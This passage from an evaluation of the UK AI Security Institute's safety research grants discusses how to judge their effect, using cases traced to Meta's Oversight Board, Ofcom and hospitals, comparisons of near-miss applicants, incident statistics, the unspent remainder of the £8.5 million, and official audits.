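Counting papers can understate a grant's value as well as overstate it. One of the 20 grants went to the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which could turn its findings into advice for its own inspectors without publishing a paper. The grant would then score zero, even though it might do more good than anything else in the programme.

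### Following one proposal at a time

The better method, though tedious, is to take a specific proposal from the research, find the organisation that was supposed to act on it, and compare the organisation's decision with the proposal. The evaluator also needs to check the dates, because a regulator may have decided before the proposal was published.

The Turing project allows such a comparison. In November 2025, Stockwell submitted *Meta Oversight Board* (2025) as evidence to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions. The submission named the institute's grant and suggested that Meta look further at fact-checking services inside its apps. Its examples included a chatbot in the Taiwanese messaging app LINE that compares links users send with claims fact-checkers have already examined, and a service Meta itself had run on WhatsApp during India's 2024 elections.

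The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerned a fake video of damage in Haifa that had more than 700,000 views on Facebook. The board found that Meta should have labelled the video as high-risk AI content, and it made seven recommendations about labels, watermarks, detection, penalties and faster review. The submission's traceable proposal, a fact-checking service inside an app, is not among them, so there is no sign that it influenced the board. The ruling and the submission both discuss an AI-generated video of an attack on a Tehran prison, but they cite the same article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, so this doesn't show that the board relied on Stockwell. The submission may still have strengthened the board's general concern.

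The project's report followed in February 2026. According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*, it recommended that the communications regulator Ofcom cover AI-generated fake news in a consultation on fraudulent advertising planned for that summer. It also recommended that chatbots warn users that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding, and that the government prepare a crisis plan. Nothing yet shows that anyone adopted these recommendations. The one to Ofcom is the easiest to check, because an evaluator can compare it with the consultation document.

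Besides writing a technical paper, the Southampton team worked on policy with Privacy International, a campaigning charity. The charity's *Nowhere to Hide?* calls itself one of the project's results and warns that companies and police could use location-guessing for profiling and covert surveillance. A fair test of its influence would be whether AI companies made their models refuse such requests, although some models already did. When Grainge's team ran its tests, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give usable coordinates for 61% of images, mostly because it declined to answer, while GPT-4.1 from the same company almost never failed. If more models refuse in 2027, that alone won't show that the project was the cause.

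Hospitals use products from Newton's Tree, the company that holds the clinical grant, but on the present evidence it would be wrong to count this as hospital adoption of the funded work. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Enabling safe and rapid AI deployment at scale* describes a Leeds hospital trust evaluating a chest X-ray tool on the company's platform. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* describes a trial there of another of the company's products, which monitors AI tools in use. Both cases concern medical images rather than text written by a language model, and neither has a known link to the grant.

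The table gives the results for six of the 20 projects that the AI Security Institute funded.

| Project | Outputs found | Furthest evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford: agents that operate computers | Paper on hijacking by altered images, mostly earlier work | None found beyond publication |
| Turing: disinformation during security incidents | Report, evidence to Meta's Oversight Board, articles | Proposals put to Ofcom, the government and the board; no adoption found |
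| Southampton: location from photographs | Technical paper and policy report | Joint work with a campaigning charity; no change by a company or regulator found |
| Newton's Tree: oversight of clinical language models | None found | Hospitals use the company's other products |
| Health and Safety Executive: high-hazard industries | None found | None found |
| Glasgow and Edinburgh: AI in wearable devices | None found | None found |

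So three of the six have public outputs, and none is documented to have changed what a hospital, regulator or company does. The six are not a random sample, and the other 14 may have done better. Ten months after the grants were due to end is also early to judge them, since academic journals and regulators are slow. The grant terms required regular progress reports, so some results may be in reports that only the institute has seen.

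The programme had three original goals. It has contributed something to the first, understanding risks, at least for disinformation and privacy. Public evidence does not show whether it met the second, widening the research community. Judging that would require knowing which researchers it paid, what they worked on before, and what they work on now. The third goal, finding mitigations to promote in later phases, depended on the programme continuing into those phases.

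### Comparing winners with near misses

Even a documented change in a hospital doesn't prove that the grant caused it, because the team might have found other money or another team might have done the same study. The usual way to estimate a grant's effect is to compare applicants who only just won with those who only just lost. If the panel could barely tell the two groups apart, later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

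Jacob and Lefgren (2011) did this for the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason the increase was so small is that many rejected applicants found funding elsewhere. In a Dutch scheme for young researchers, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found that applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it. Winning one grant evidently helps in winning others, so a funder shouldn't treat its grantees' later awards as proof that it chose well.

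The British programme is too small for this method to give a firm answer. Suppose that an evaluator compares the ten lowest-scoring winners with the ten highest-scoring losers. One in five of the losers' ideas reaches a deployer anyway, and a grant doubles that to two in five, which would be an excellent result. By the formula used earlier for the trial in councils, the number needed in each group is

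*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

so the institute would have to run about eight rounds of the same size to detect it reliably. With ten in each group, the grant would have to raise the rate from 20% to more than 70%.

Another difficulty is that the institute made the final selection itself and considered the programme's aims as well as the panel's advice, so the winners may not be the 20 highest scorers. A losing bid is a fair comparison if it was rejected because it overlapped with another, but not if the institute thought its subject unimportant. Choosing by lottery among bids of similar merit would have solved this. The earlier argument for a lottery was that it breaks ties fairly, but the comparison it makes possible is probably a better reason to use one.

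It would still be worth interviewing the 62 shortlisted teams that were not funded. They had all written full proposals, so an evaluator could ask each one whether it did the study, who paid, and how much smaller or later the study was. If most of them went ahead, the programme's additionality was low. At a day per team and £400 a day, following up all 82 shortlisted teams would cost about £33,000, or less than 1% of the £4 million. Unfunded teams have no duty to reply, so a future application form should ask applicants to agree to one short interview.

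### Why a fall in harm proves little

Ministers would like to know whether people are safer. The number of incidents that an organisation records depends on at least three things:

recorded incidents = uses × share that go wrong × share that somebody reports

Reported incidents can rise even when funded research has made an application safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health service's assistant writes 100,000 summaries a year and 2% contain a serious mistake. Staff report one mistake in twenty, so the service records 100 incidents. A funded study then leads to a better checking procedure that halves the rate of serious mistakes to 1%. Meanwhile, the assistant becomes popular and writes 300,000 summaries a year, and staff who have learned what to look for report one mistake in ten. The service now records 300 incidents a year.

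A change of definition can have the same effect. According to Duke-Margolis, 2025 guidance from two American health bodies counts near misses and declining performance as patient safety events. A hospital that adopts this definition will report more events that year, even if nothing has happened to its patients. British evaluators have a more basic problem, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents.

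A real fall in mistakes might be due to a better model rather than the new procedure. Introducing the procedure at different times in different places helps to separate the two effects. If twenty hospitals start in random order, two a month, then each month the evaluator can compare those that have started with those that haven't. A new model that reaches every hospital on the same day affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out. The funder has to arrange this before the rollout, and it works only for findings that somebody can turn into a procedure, not for a report that made Ofcom slightly more alert to fake news.

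### The rest of the £8.5 million

The UK government said in October 2024 that the first phase was worth £4 million of the promised £8.5 million, with the rest to follow "in due course" as further phases opened. The general election had taken place three months earlier, so the new ministers had adopted the promise. There is no good evidence that the institute ever offered applicants the remaining £4.5 million, which is more than half of the total.

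However, *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, a post by the algorithm auditing company BABL AI, says that in July 2025 the technology ministry confirmed a second phase of £4–4.5 million, with a call in October and decisions by early 2026. No official page appears to support this. The post also mentions a "Toronto follow-up" to the 2024 AI summit, but the next summits in that series took place in Paris and New Delhi. It is safer to treat the second phase as unconfirmed.

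The money may have gone to a related purpose. In March 2025 the UK government opened the Challenge Fund with £5 million, close to the missing amount. But that fund had its own aims and was open to researchers worldwide, and nobody seems to have said that it replaced the later phases. If it did, researchers could have learned from a sentence on the grants page that they should stop waiting. That sentence would also have explained what happened to the May 2024 promise to develop the best proposals into longer projects, since there is no public record of any follow-on award.

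The Alignment Project has a similar gap, although its first round was much larger. In March 2026, Cummings still expected a second round that summer (*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, 2026). The AI Security Institute later said on the project's page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer further academic grants. It is unclear whether those grants have opened. The institute's extra £120 million could pay for them, unless it is all spent on in-house work. Two of the project's partners have meanwhile backed the separate fund for multi-agent safety.

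Gaps in funding make a programme less useful and harder to judge. A team with a one-year grant has to start looking for more money within months of hiring, and if its members leave the field, an evaluator can't tell whether the research was poor or the money ran out. A funder that can't promise a second round should say so when it opens the first, and could hold back perhaps a tenth of the budget to extend the few projects whose findings a deployer wants to use.

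### Audits and parliamentary reviews

Official reviews have covered related subjects but have not assessed whether the funding worked. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused. The request was about the institute's own testing, not its grants. The National Audit Office reported the same year on how government departments use AI, but did not cover whether research has made that use safer.

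In December 2023, before the United States had awarded much public money for AI safety research, the leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They worried that it would fund outside groups without an open competition. They also complained that findings in the field often cited one another and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism. The letter is a useful warning about how recipients are chosen, but it was written too early to show whether the funding worked.

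In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticised vague investment targets for AI and found that the European Commission lacked a proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed. The audit covered EU spending on AI in general rather than safety research, but a funder that doesn't follow up its ordinary AI projects is unlikely to have better records for its safety projects. Canadian law generally requires departments to review each continuing grant programme every five years. Canada founded its AI safety institute in November 2024, so a review on that timetable might not appear until 2029.

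For a programme of one-year grants, that is too late to affect the next call. A lighter review when the grants end, another a year later and a last one after three years would suit the subject better, if the same people keep the records throughout. The reviews could use a few measures.

| Measure | Data needed | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Start date of the work, all funders, and links between versions | Splitting one study into several papers; crediting finished work to a new grant |
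| Changes by deployers | A signed statement of what changed, when and why | Asking a friendly hospital to sign for a change it had already planned |
| Changes by regulators or standards bodies | The proposal and the final text, with dates | Recommending what the regulator is about to do anyway |
| Serious mistakes per 1,000 outputs | Samples from before and after, marked by people who don't know which is which | Choosing easy cases; narrowing the definition of "serious" |
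| Recorded incidents | Number of uses and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported | Discouraging staff from reporting |
| Difference between winners and near misses | Panel scores and follow-up interviews with both groups | Choosing the outcome to compare after seeing the results |
| Researchers still in the field | Each person's work before the grant and two years after it | Relabelling other research as safety research |
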